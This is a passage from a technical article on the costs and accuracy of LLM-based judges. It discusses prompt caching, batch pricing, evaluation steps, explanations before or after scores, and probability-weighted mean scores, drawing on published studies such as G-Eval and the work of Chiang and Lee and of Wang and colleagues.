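A judge that scores the record of an agent's work may have to read 20,000 tokens. With GPT-6.2 Sol, that input costs 4 cents, and 500 reasoning tokens raise the price of the call by only 12%. For a judge that checks a one-line answer with a 200-token prompt, the same 500 tokens raise the price from 0.09 to 0.59 cents, more than six times as much.

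The price per token can also rise for very long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token, for both input and output, when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A developer who puts dozens of long candidates into one listwise call could therefore pay more than expected.

### Prompt caching and batch discounts

The prompts for an article's 16 summaries all contain that article, and every prompt for coherence contains the same instructions. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins the same way. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs a twentieth of the normal price. OpenAI charges the same proportions for GPT-6.2 Sol, but its shortest storage period is 30 minutes. Google adds an hourly storage fee.

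Scoring 16 summaries of a 20,000-token report on four criteria takes 64 calls. Without caching, reading the report 64 times on Sonnet 5.5 costs 2.56 dollars. With caching, the first call stores the report for 5 cents and the other 63 reuse it for a total of 12.6 cents, so reading costs about 18 cents. Reasoning then becomes the main expense. At 550 output tokens per call, the output costs 35 cents, which is much less than the cost of reading the report without caching but twice the cost of reading it with caching.

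The order of the prompt affects the cost, because the cache only works up to the first token that differs. G-Eval puts the criterion and the evaluation steps before the article, so each criterion needs its own stored copy of the report, and the reading costs 32 cents. Putting the report first avoids this, although a developer should check that the scores stay the same. The calls also can't all start at once, because the first has to store the text before the others can reuse it.

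According to OpenAI's guide to caching, a prompt must have at least 1,024 tokens to qualify for the discount on GPT-5.6 and later models, so the 1,000-token SummEval prompt doesn't qualify.

Batch processing is simpler, because the developer just submits many requests together and waits for the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half price for batched input and output. This suits evaluations because usually nobody is waiting for a particular score. The SummEval run on Sonnet 5.5 falls to 8 dollars without reasoning and 24 dollars with it, and Anthropic applies its caching discount on top. OpenAI also takes 30% off some background requests if it has up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it has eight. Pointwise calls can all go into one batch, as can comparisons with a baseline or a random sample of pairs. Sorting can't be done in one batch, because the choice of which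 pairs to compare depends on earlier verdicts.

### Does a request for 20 samples bill the input once?

G-Eval samples 20 answers from the same prompt. If the provider charges for that prompt only once, the extra answers add little cost beyond their output tokens. Some APIs have allowed this through a setting for the number of answers per request. In *Clarification on token pricing for multiple completions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-4 Turbo used 211 input tokens for either one answer or ten, while output rose from 100 tokens to 1,000.

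Google still offers a setting that returns several answers to one request, as a preview feature, and charges for the input once and for the output of every answer. OpenAI's newer models reject this setting, even with a value of 1, so 20 samples need 20 requests, each with its own input charge.

At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices and without reasoning, 20 samples for each of the 6,400 prompts would cost about $77 if the input were billed once per prompt. Separate requests bill the input again for each sample, which raises the cost to $320. With reasoning, the two costs are $717 and $960. The relative difference is smaller because the judge reasons afresh for every sample, and no setting avoids that charge.

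How many times the provider charges for the input mattered more for GPT-4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed a 2023 version at 30 dollars per million input tokens. At that price, the input for the SummEval run costs 192 dollars if the provider charges for it once, and 3,840 dollars if it charges 20 times.

Caching avoids most of the extra input cost of drawing 20 samples when the prompt is long enough. The first request is billed at 1.25 times the input price and the other 19 at a twentieth of it, so the input costs 2.2 times as much as a single reading instead of 20 times. The samples remain independent, because caching reuses only the processing of the prompt. The SummEval prompt is below the minimum length for caching, but adding 50 tokens of instructions would take it over and make 20 samples much cheaper.

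### Scoring several criteria in one call

A developer can also put all four criteria on one form, so the judge reads each article and summary once instead of four times. A prompt with all four sets of instructions grows to 1,900 tokens, and the answers take 200 tokens. Without reasoning, the cost of the SummEval run on GPT-6.2 Sol falls from $16 to about $9.30. Longer texts bring larger savings, up to almost three quarters of the cost.

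The drawback is that earlier scores can influence later ones, because the model predicts each score from text that includes the previous scores. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a summary a 2 or a 4 for consistency. Its mean score for relevance is 2.6 after a 2 and 3.4 after a 4. The average over both cases is 3.0, but a single call reports either 2.6 or 3.4, depending on the consistency score. Weighting by probability doesn't help, because the probabilities for relevance already depend on the consistency score. Psychologists call a similar tendency in human raters the halo effect.

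Reversing the order of the criteria on a few hundred candidates would show how much the order affects a given judge's scores. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, as in *STELLAR-E* and Frohn's study, avoids the problem. For long texts, caching makes separate calls almost as cheap as a combined one, so there is less reason to combine them. Combining can still save money when the judge reasons before scoring, because reasoning once about four criteria may take far fewer tokens than reasoning four times, though the judge may also reason less about each criterion.

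### What pointwise scoring gains and loses

A pointwise score doesn't depend on the other candidates, so a developer can compare a summarizer's average of 3.6 today with another's 3.4 from March. The comparison is valid only if the judge model, prompt and settings have stayed the same, and providers regularly retire models. Rescoring 50 old summaries on all four criteria would show whether the judge's scores have shifted, and costs 50 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol.

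A judge that scores each text separately can give two texts the same score. When Wang and colleagues took the most probable score on a nine-point scale, GPT-4o tied 17% of RewardBench's pairs and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B tied 35%. Using the mean score, weighted by the probability of each score, breaks most ties. This adds no cost if the provider supplies the probabilities, but otherwise the developer has to pay for repeated samples to estimate the mean. Even with mean scores, the judge can miss small differences that would show in a direct comparison.

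A mixed scheme keeps most of the saving. The judge scores 100 candidates individually, then compares only the best five with each other, in both orders. This takes 120 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. The scheme makes most sense with a strong judge, since Wang and colleagues found pairwise ranking more accurate than pointwise scoring for GPT-4o but often less accurate for smaller models. However, a low score in the first round can eliminate the best candidate before any comparison.

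## Evaluation steps and written explanations in the prompt

Evaluation steps add input tokens to every call, and written explanations add output tokens, which cost more. Whether either is worth the money depends on how much closer it brings the scores to human ratings.

### What the steps add

In the G-Eval paper, removing the evaluation steps often changed GPT-4's correlation with human ratings by less than 0.02. Chiang and Lee tested whether such differences were statistically significant and whether they held for another model and dataset. They used ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) and averaged 20 ratings per text, sampled at temperature 1. They compared prompts with and without the steps, and in both cases the judge could answer only with a number.

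They compared the correlations with Williams's test, which accounts for how strongly the two sets of judge scores correlate with each other. An ordinary test would assume that the two correlations are independent, but both come from the same texts and human ratings. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), a difference of about 0.03 would be significant at the 5% level on SummEval's 1,600 summaries, and about 0.07 on Topical-Chat's 360 responses.

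These are the values of Pearson's *r*, pooled over each dataset:

| Criterion | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.468 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.549 |
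| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.311 |

All four differences on SummEval are significant, including the loss on fluency. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference to the first three criteria and lowered agreement on groundedness. But when Chiang and Lee calculated agreement by comparing only responses to the same conversation, the steps raised it slightly on groundedness, from 0.666 to 0.685, and lowered it on engagingness, from 0.631 to 0.579.

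The three steps for fluency are to read the summary, evaluate its fluency on a scale of 1 to 5, and provide the rating. They add nothing to the rest of the prompt, yet they lowered the correlation by 0.042, exactly as much as the steps for consistency raised it. Apparently, wording alone can produce differences of this size, and Williams's test accounts for chance in the choice of texts but not in the wording of a prompt. The gain of 0.106 on coherence is harder to explain by wording alone. Chiang and Lee were not surprised by the mixed results, because the steps often just paraphrase the criterion.

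*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested evaluation steps alongside much more detailed criteria. In its method, AutoCalibrate, GPT-4 reads texts that experts have scored and drafts criteria by inferring the rules behind the scores. The researchers keep the drafts that produce the closest agreement with the experts, and GPT-4 revises them after seeing cases where the scores still differ. With the resulting criteria, GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.523 both with and without evaluation steps, and the correlation on each criterion changed by no more than 0.005.

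Removing the criteria lowered the average more. In the main experiment, it fell from 0.529 to 0.493 on SummEval and from 0.638 to 0.578 on NewsRoom, another set of rated news summaries. Liu, Yang and colleagues suspect that evaluation steps work by clarifying the rubric, so they have little to clarify when the prompt already has good criteria. This seems right, but criteria fitted to expert scores are about as informative as criteria can be, so steps may still help someone who starts from a one-line definition.

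### Asking for more than a number

Chiang and Lee then left out the evaluation steps and compared four versions of the prompt that differed only at the end. The score-only version keeps G-Eval's form. The free-answer version replaces the form with a question, such as how coherent the summary is and how well its sentences fit together. In the rate-then-explain version, the judge gives a rating and then a rationale on the next line. The analyse-then-rate version is the only one with a chain of thought in the ordinary sense, because the judge writes a concise analysis of the text before rating it.

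The results on SummEval, again as Pearson's *r*, were:

| End of the prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.498 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.524 |

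Both explanation prompts beat the score-only prompt on every criterion, and in most cases the gain was much larger than from adding evaluation steps. When GPT-3.5 wrote its analysis before the score, it reached 0.635 on coherence, compared with the 0.581 that Chiang and Lee calculated from G-Eval's released GPT-4 responses. Letting the model answer freely also helped on every criterion except relevance, where the question was clumsy. It asked both whether the summary was relevant and whether it contained only important information, which are yes-or-no questions, but called for one answer on a scale of 1 to 5.

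The Topical-Chat results are harder to use. Chiang and Lee calculated *r* both across all responses and within each conversation, and for most prompts the two calculations give quite different values. For analyse-then-rate, however, all four values are identical in both tables, so one row is almost certainly a copying error. (Some of the Kendall figures in the pooled table also repeat from one row to the next, which is why only Pearson's *r* appears here.) These are averages over the four criteria:

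| End of the prompt | All responses pooled | Within each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.442 | 0.559 |
| Free answer | 0.541 | 0.630 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.537 | 0.619 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.603 | 0.603 |

If the pooled row is the wrong one, analysing first did slightly worse than giving a free answer. Within conversations, neither explanation prompt beat the score-only prompt on coherence or engagingness, and the average gain came from naturalness and groundedness. Chiang and Lee advise always having ChatGPT explain or analyse when it rates. Their evidence is good for summaries but less consistent for dialogue.

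Explanations also made the scores less sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. When Chiang and Lee added a preamble describing the judge as a helpful, polite and honest assistant, G-Eval's prompt, which includes evaluation steps and asks only for a score, fell from 0.450 to 0.325 on coherence. Rate-then-explain rose from 0.557 to 0.596, and analyse-then-rate fell from 0.635 to 0.596. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 also had little effect on rate-then-explain, but analyse-then-rate dropped from 0.444 to 0.319 on relevance.

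Adding the evaluation steps to rate-then-explain again had mixed effects on Topical-Chat, raising pooled correlations by 0.030 to 0.046 on three criteria and lowering them by 0.025 on groundedness.

### Why would an explanation help after the score?

The gain from asking for a rating first and an explanation second is puzzling, because a language model writes from left to right and its rating can't depend on an explanation it hasn't written yet. Only the request for an explanation, which is already in the prompt, can affect the rating.

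Chiang and Lee suggest that a model told to explain its rating afterward tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to people's. They didn't test this, and their free-answer results are evidence that it isn't the full explanation. The free-answer prompt didn't ask for a rationale, and most answers were only a number. Free answers still raised the average on SummEval by 0.087, more than half of the gain from rate-then-explain, and did as well as rate-then-explain on Topical-Chat.

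So asking for only a score seems to make GPT-3.5 a worse judge. The restriction to scores may be the cause, or free answers may do better because their question repeats the criterion just before the judge answers. Chiang and Lee changed both at once. Their suggestion about ease of explanation could still account for the rest of the gain on SummEval, where rate-then-explain beat free answers clearly on coherence and relevance but not on consistency or fluency. Requesting something irrelevant after the rating, such as a translation of the summary, could test this. If that helped as much as a rationale, ease of explanation couldn't be the reason.

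Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, showed that changing only what the prompt asks a model to write can change its scores. They had GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). The GPT-3.5 version that Chiang and Lee used gave an average of 4.03 when it wrote only a score, 4.66 when reasons followed the score, and 5.78 when reasons came first. The direction of the change varied with a GPT-4 version from November 2023. Asking for reasons after the score raised its average from 6.74 to 7.69 under one description of the output format and lowered it from 8.18 to 7.55 under another. Chen and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with, and shifting every score by the same amount would leave a correlation unchanged anyway, so their experiment is not evidence that asking for reasons brings scores closer to people's.

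If requesting an explanation is enough to improve agreement with people, a developer can include the request and cut the output off after the rating. The prompt for summaries in AutoCalibrate comes close to this. It calls for a score and then the reasoning, but the output limit was 20 tokens, so the judge could write only a few words of reasoning. In the earlier SummEval example, skipping a 500-token explanation would save two thirds of the cost. The explanation is still worth paying for if someone will read it.

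Putting the score before the rationale can also keep mistakes in the rationale from affecting the score. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a model to grade essays and found that it did better when it gave each score before its rationale than after it.

### When the criteria are already detailed

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied the criteria and the reasoning together. Their main test set, BIGGEN-Bench, has hand-written criteria and covers nine kinds of open-ended task, including instruction following and tool use. The judge scored answers from three weaker models on a scale of 1 to 5. Its full prompt included a reference answer worth a 5 and a description of what each score means. The researchers sampled five scores per answer at temperature 1 and averaged them.

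The table gives the correlation with human scores when GPT-4o was the judge:

| What the prompt contains | Score only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Reasoning made almost no difference when the judge had the detailed criteria. It added 0.021 when the judge had only the reference answer, and 0.065 when it had neither. The criteria helped much more than the reasoning. A judge that had the criteria and wrote only a score (0.641) did better than one that had only the reference answer and reasoned first (0.591).

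In the prompts without criteria, Yamauchi and colleagues used a general instruction from MT-Bench to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They therefore compared a general standard with one written for the task, which is the choice most developers face.

Reasoning also made repeated scores more consistent when the criteria were missing. Krippendorff's alpha across the five samples rose from 0.818 to 0.909 when the prompt included only the reference answer, but stayed at about 0.91 with the full prompt. Reasoning may help a judge interpret vague instructions more consistently, though not necessarily as people would.

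How the five samples were combined mattered more than reasoning did once the criteria were in place. The alternative to sampling is greedy decoding, which is the same as a temperature of 0. These results are for the full prompt:

| Judge | Greedy | Majority of five | Median of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, score only | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.666 |
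| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning first | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.641 |

Averaging did best for both judges, probably because a mean can fall between two whole scores. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging scores without reasoning as the cheaper option. This costs less than averaging five scores with reasoning, but it can cost more than a single call with reasoning. For the SummEval prompt on GPT-6.2 Sol, one reasoning call costs 0.75 cents and five separate score-only calls cost 1.25 cents. The five scores would cost 0.45 cents if the provider billed the input only once.

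Short criteria can work as well as detailed ones. GPT-4o's scores correlated best with human scores when the prompt described only the lowest and highest scores, and descriptions of 2, 3 and 4 made little difference. Liu, Yang and colleagues similarly found no significant difference between general descriptions of good and bad summaries and criteria that described every score.

### Explaining the task once

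If clearer instructions account for the gain, a judge that reasons about the task once should do about as well as one that reasons about every candidate. *SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) makes almost this comparison. Before any scoring, the model takes G-Eval's prompt for a criterion and generates an explanation of what the task means and how it relates to the model's existing knowledge. The same explanation then goes into the prompt for every candidate.

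They compared this method with G-Eval's prompt and with Chiang and Lee's analyse-then-rate. These are average Spearman correlations with human ratings from a single run at temperature 0:

| Judge | Dataset | G-Eval prompt | Analyse, then rate | SEEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Topical-Chat | 0.580 | 0.640 | 0.655 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SummEval | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.524 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Topical-Chat | 0.688 | 0.662 | 0.696 |
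| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SummEval | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| Command R+ | Topical-Chat | 0.590 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Command R+ | SummEval | 0.505 | 0.462 | 0.521 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Topical-Chat | 0.654 | 0.684 | 0.688 |
| Mistral Large 2 | SummEval | 0.520 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

SEEval had the highest average in every row, sometimes by very little. Analyse-then-rate, which analyses each candidate before scoring it, beat G-Eval's prompt in five of the eight rows, once by only 0.001, and did clearly worse with Command R+. Wu and colleagues report no significance tests. When they averaged 20 samples from Claude 3 Sonnet instead, SEEval and analyse-then-rate were practically equal (0.652 and 0.649 on Topical-Chat, 0.528 and 0.530 on SummEval).

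In the paper's sample outputs, the judge gave a score before writing anything about the candidate and then explained the score, with both the G-Eval baseline prompt and SEEval's prompt. The analyse-then-rate judge wrote its analysis first and on average did no better.

One of the samples shows how an analysis can go wrong. A dialogue system had to use the fact that Bill Murray considers *Kung Fu Hustle* the supreme achievement of modern comedy, but it replied only that it agreed and loved the movie. The human annotation for groundedness was 0 because the reply doesn't use the fact. The analyse-then-rate judge gave it a 1, reasoning that loving the movie amounted to agreeing with Murray. SEEval's judge gave it a 0. The analyse-then-rate judge interpreted "using the fact" too loosely, and more analysis based on the same interpretation wouldn't have helped.

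SEEval's other example is less convincing. A summary of an article about a whale's record migration had a human rating of 2 for consistency, which concerns factual errors. SEEval's judge also gave it a 2, but its explanation describes the summary as factually correct and marks it down for leaving things out. The explanation also quotes a sentence that isn't in the summary. The score still counts as perfect agreement with people, even though the judge's reason for it is wrong.

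Wu and colleagues describe SEEval as 20 times more efficient, but the saving comes from running the judge once instead of 20 times. G-Eval's prompt and analyse-then-rate can also be run once. On Topical-Chat, a single run took 1,607 seconds with SEEval and 1,574 with analyse-then-rate. SEEval's prompts were also longer, averaging 6,024 tokens against 4,235. At late-2026 prices, the extra 1,800 input tokens cost about as much as 360 output tokens, but prompt caching can remove most of that cost because the added text is the same for every candidate.

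### Judges that can't use the rubric

A clearer rubric helps only if the judge can apply it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They copied reports and records of the agents' work and inserted one flaw into each copy, such as a wrong citation or an invented fact. A scoring judge succeeds only if it scores the original higher than the flawed copy, so a tie counts as a failure. The test uses known errors rather than human ratings as its standard. Even the best judge succeeded on only 47.5% of the reports when it scored each report as a whole.

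Rubrics with separate scores for qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy improved how every judge in the comparison scored reports. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored reports in pieces, a rubric raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 56.9%. Results were mixed on the agents' step-by-step records. A rubric lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 34.3% to 21.4% on individual steps, probably because the judge had to read a long record and score several similar qualities separately.

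The researchers then measured how the gain from a rubric changed when the judge wrote a short analysis before scoring. The gain grew mainly for the stronger judges on final reports, and the effect on step-by-step records was mixed. They conclude that reasoning helps only judges that can already use the rubric. *Time to REFLECT* shows this result in a chart without exact figures, so it is better evidence for the overall pattern than for the size of the changes.

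This seems to contradict Yamauchi and colleagues, who found that reasoning stopped helping once the judge had good criteria. The tasks may explain the difference. BIGGEN-Bench's criteria and reference answer come close to specifying what the judge should look for. A judge given a rubric with general headings has to search a long report for flaws such as a wrong citation, and writing out an analysis can help it find them.

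*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that weaker judges often became much less consistent on hard items when they had to give a verdict without explaining it first, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or even improved. The study measured the consistency of verdicts, not their agreement with people, so reasoning may make a weak judge more consistent without making it better at finding flaws.

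### Reasoning or a clearer specification?

Most of the gain in these experiments seems to come from the prompt, not from reasoning about the candidate. In Chiang and Lee's SummEval results, switching from a bare score to rate-then-explain raised the average correlation by 0.151. The judge rated before explaining, so its written reasoning can't account for that gain. Moving the analysis ahead of the rating added only 0.026. At temperature 0.3, however, rate-then-explain did better, averaging 0.485 against 0.446 for analyse-then-rate.

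A clearer specification doesn't explain all of the 0.151 gain. Asking for a rationale doesn't define coherence any better, and part of the gain may come from dropping an awkward form. The better evidence that specification matters is that AutoCalibrate's criteria made the evaluation steps redundant, and that GPT-4o stopped benefiting from reasoning when it had criteria written for the task.

Reasoning still helps when the instructions lack detail, or when a strong judge has to search a long text for errors. But Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it narrows the score distribution, and it can also make the judge follow a bad rubric more closely. When Chiang and Lee tried G-Eval's mismatched fluency prompt, the correlation for analyse-then-rate fell significantly, probably because a judge that writes an analysis follows the stated criteria more strictly.

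*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) extends the idea of a fixed specification. Its method, RULERS, fixes the interpretation of the rubric in advance, ties each judgement to evidence in the text, and adjusts the scores to human raters' scale. Its scores agreed better with human scores in most settings across four benchmarks. Because the method combines three changes, the overall result doesn't show how much the fixed interpretation contributed.

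A rubric can also become clearer without better matching the annotators' standards. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited rubrics without seeing any human labels, and five judges then scored texts from three benchmarks. The edited rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but not more with people. The original rubrics were the guidelines that came with the human labels, so Claude had no other information about the annotators' standards.

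## Reading a score from the model's probabilities, and how reasoning narrows them

A written explanation changes both the digit a judge gives and the probabilities that G-Eval and similar methods use to compute a mean score. Wang and colleagues measured both effects in 2025 and found that judges often did better without an explanation when the mean was used as the score.

The experiments used GPT-4o and three small open models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which specializes in evaluation. The prompt listed seven broad qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, and called for a whole-number score from 1 to 9. In one version, the judge wrote a short explanation at temperature 0 before scoring, and in the other it gave only a score. The experiments measured preference accuracy on RewardBench and on MT-Bench's unanimous comparisons.

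These are the RewardBench accuracies for pointwise scoring, in percent. They average the benchmark's four sections equally.

| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

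The mean beat the mode for every judge, with or without an explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested two pairwise formats, and overall the mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. Each case combines one judge, one format and one prompt version with one of five test sets (MT-Bench and the four sections of RewardBench). The cases share judges and test items, so they are much weaker evidence than 120 independent trials.

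### Why the mean does better

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most probable scores were tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs. The mean picked the right answer in 72% of those pairs, while a tie counts as 50%. An extra 22 points on 17% of the pairs adds about 3.7 points overall, close to the actual gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. Where the most probable scores differed, the mode and the mean were about equally accurate.

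Breaking ties raises a judge's preference accuracy, so the mean might have less of an advantage on human ratings. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open judges on datasets including SummEval and Topical-Chat. The mean had the higher rank correlation in most of the runs where they could calculate one, although the best rating scale varied with the judge and dataset.

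Wang and colleagues also tried comparing answers by more than their means. One method, the risk-averse mean, subtracts a penalty for probability below the mean:

$$\text{score} = \mu - \sqrt{\sum_i p(s_i)\,\max(\mu - s_i,\,0)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary mean. The Merson summary in the G-Eval example had a mean of 2.59, as did a distribution with 0.47 on "1" and 0.53 on "4". The risk-averse mean is 2.07 for the Merson summary and 1.50 for the split distribution. In the tests without an explanation, using the risk-averse mean raised RewardBench accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. These gains are small compared with the gain from replacing the mode with the mean.

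### How an explanation narrows the distribution

Suppose a judge scores two answers to a question about a tax rule. Answer A leaves out an exception that affects few people, while answer B is complete. If the judge scores A without reasoning first, it may put some probability on 6, which would fit if the omission matters, and more on 7, which would fit if it doesn't.

If the judge explains first, it writes only one explanation. At temperature 0, it might write that the answer is accurate and clear, and never mention the exception. It then predicts the score from text that already contains this praise, so a 7 becomes almost certain. A 6 loses most of its probability because it would have followed from an explanation the judge didn't write.

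The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Answer | Explanation | p(5) | p(6) | p(7) | p(8) | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 7 | 6.71 |
| B | No | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 7 | 7.10 |
| A | Yes | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 7 | 6.99 |
| B | Yes | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 7 | 7.01 |

The mode is 7 in every row. Without an explanation, B has the higher mean by 0.39, but adding one shrinks the difference to 0.02. Slightly different wording in either explanation could reverse such a small difference, so the mean now provides little more information than the mode.

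For a judge that explains first, the probability of score $s$ for candidate $x$, taken over every explanation $r$ it might write, is

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, r)$$

A single run gives only the score probabilities $p(s \mid x, r)$ for one explanation $r$. The full distribution is a sum over possible explanations, weighted by their probabilities, and is usually wider because it includes the differences between them. A judge that scores immediately doesn't calculate this sum, but its probabilities can still reflect several possible assessments of the candidate.

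The measured distributions narrowed, as this account predicts. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, a drop from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. Llama's standard deviation fell from 0.101 to 0.060 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The ties also fit this account. With an explanation, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 13% of pairs instead of 17%, but the mean broke 64% of these ties correctly instead of 72%. For Llama, ties fell from 35% to 27% of pairs, and the mean's accuracy on them fell from 69% to 60%.

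### When the explanation costs accuracy

Narrowing can't fully explain the lost accuracy, because GPT-4o's distribution narrowed more than Llama's and its accuracy hardly changed. An explanation can also change which score is most probable. When that score was used as the judge's score, explaining first raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 85.1% and lowered Llama's from 72.2% to 69.6%. GPT-4o's explanations seem to have improved the most probable score enough to make up for most of the information lost from the probabilities, while Llama's lost that information and also made the most probable score less accurate.

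On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's mean-based accuracy was 83.6% with an explanation and 83.2% without, which wasn't a significant difference. Llama's fell from 81.5% without an explanation to 78.7% with one. GPT-4o's confidence also matched people less well after an explanation. When Wang and colleagues compared the strength of its preferences with the average human vote, this time including comparisons where people disagreed, the mean squared error was 0.115 with an explanation and 0.097 without.

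When the mean was the score, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases, counting both pointwise scoring and the format where the judge scores two answers together. The small models account for much of this. With pointwise scoring, they did better without an explanation in 13 of 15 cases, but GPT-4o did so in only two of five.

For Llama and Prometheus, the largest pointwise losses were in RewardBench's reasoning section, where adding an explanation lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% and Prometheus's from 77.6% to 61.3%. A short explanation is far less than a full attempt at the problem, and if a weak judge misses an error and writes that the solution is sound, its score will reflect that mistake. The losses are still surprising, since reasoning ought to help with errors that a judge can check.

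These results seem to conflict with those of Chiang and Lee, whose judge agreed better with human ratings of summaries when it analysed them first. But Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings, each with its own analysis, which restores some of the variation that a single explanation removes. Yamauchi and colleagues likewise averaged five samples in the experiment where reasoning helped GPT-4o most. Wang and colleagues used one explanation per answer, so their results don't show that averaging over many explanations is worse than scoring without any.

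Other differences could matter too. Wang and colleagues used one unoptimized prompt for each setting. They tested the judges on preferences between answers, while Chiang and Lee measured correlations with ratings. The explanations were brief, and none of the four judges was a reasoning model. A long built-in reasoning trace might narrow the scores even more, but the model might also find errors that it would miss in a short explanation.

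### Pairs and lists

In pairwise judging, the effect of an explanation depends on whether the judge scores both answers or only says which is better. Wang and colleagues tested both formats. The table gives the judges' RewardBench accuracy in percent, using the mean of the probabilities and both orders of the answers.

| Judge | Two scores, with explanation | Two scores, without | Verdict, with explanation | Verdict, without |
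|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.1 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.1 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.1 | 71.0 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 70.5 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

The small models needed the explanation when they chose between two answers. On MT-Bench, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4% with an explanation to 33.4% without one, well below chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts takes a stronger judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses from narrower probabilities. Scoring both answers may work as a reasoning step, which would explain why the small models did well without an explanation when they gave scores.

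All three small judges were most accurate on RewardBench when they scored each answer separately, took the mean and wrote no explanation. On MT-Bench, however, Mistral did better scoring two answers together (80.4%) than separately (74.0%).

Probabilities also help when a pairwise judge changes its verdict after the answers are swapped. Suppose it gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when A comes second. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability is 65%, which favours A. Llama's verdicts often changed with the order. When it could also declare a tie and explained its verdict before giving it, combining the most probable verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%.

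Explanations made the worst order effects larger. For GPT-4o's verdicts on RewardBench, the average difference between the two orders was about the same with and without an explanation, but the mean squared difference, which gives more weight to large differences, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without.

Wang and colleagues tested listwise judging only with GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, it ranked six answers at once, either directly or after writing out a verdict on every pair. Direct ranking put 86.8% of the pairs in the order people preferred, against 83.7% with the written verdicts. It also beat pointwise scoring without an explanation, which reached 83.2% with the mean. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content, direct ranking again did better (69.9% against 62.4%). However, it favoured answers that appeared early in the prompt more strongly than ranking after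 written verdicts did.

Using probabilities made little difference to the accuracy of these lists, but it reduced the squared error of the pairwise preferences. In direct ranking on MT-Bench, this error fell from 0.168 to 0.133, so the probabilities better reflected how strongly people preferred one answer to another.

### Nine points or 99

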